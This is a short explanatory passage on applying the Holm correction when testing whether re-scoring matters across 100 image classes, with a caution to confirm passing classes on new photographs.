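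If re-scoring made no real difference to any of 100 classes, about five would still exceed 3.84 by chance. The Holm correction, which both Traub and colleagues and Kalita and Singh applied, allows for this. It starts with the most extreme class, whose p-value must be below 0.05 / 100. The next must be below 0.05 / 99, and so on until a class fails. A class that passes still needs a check on new photographs before the designer exempts it from re-scoring, because the problem will tend to look worse in the data used to find it.
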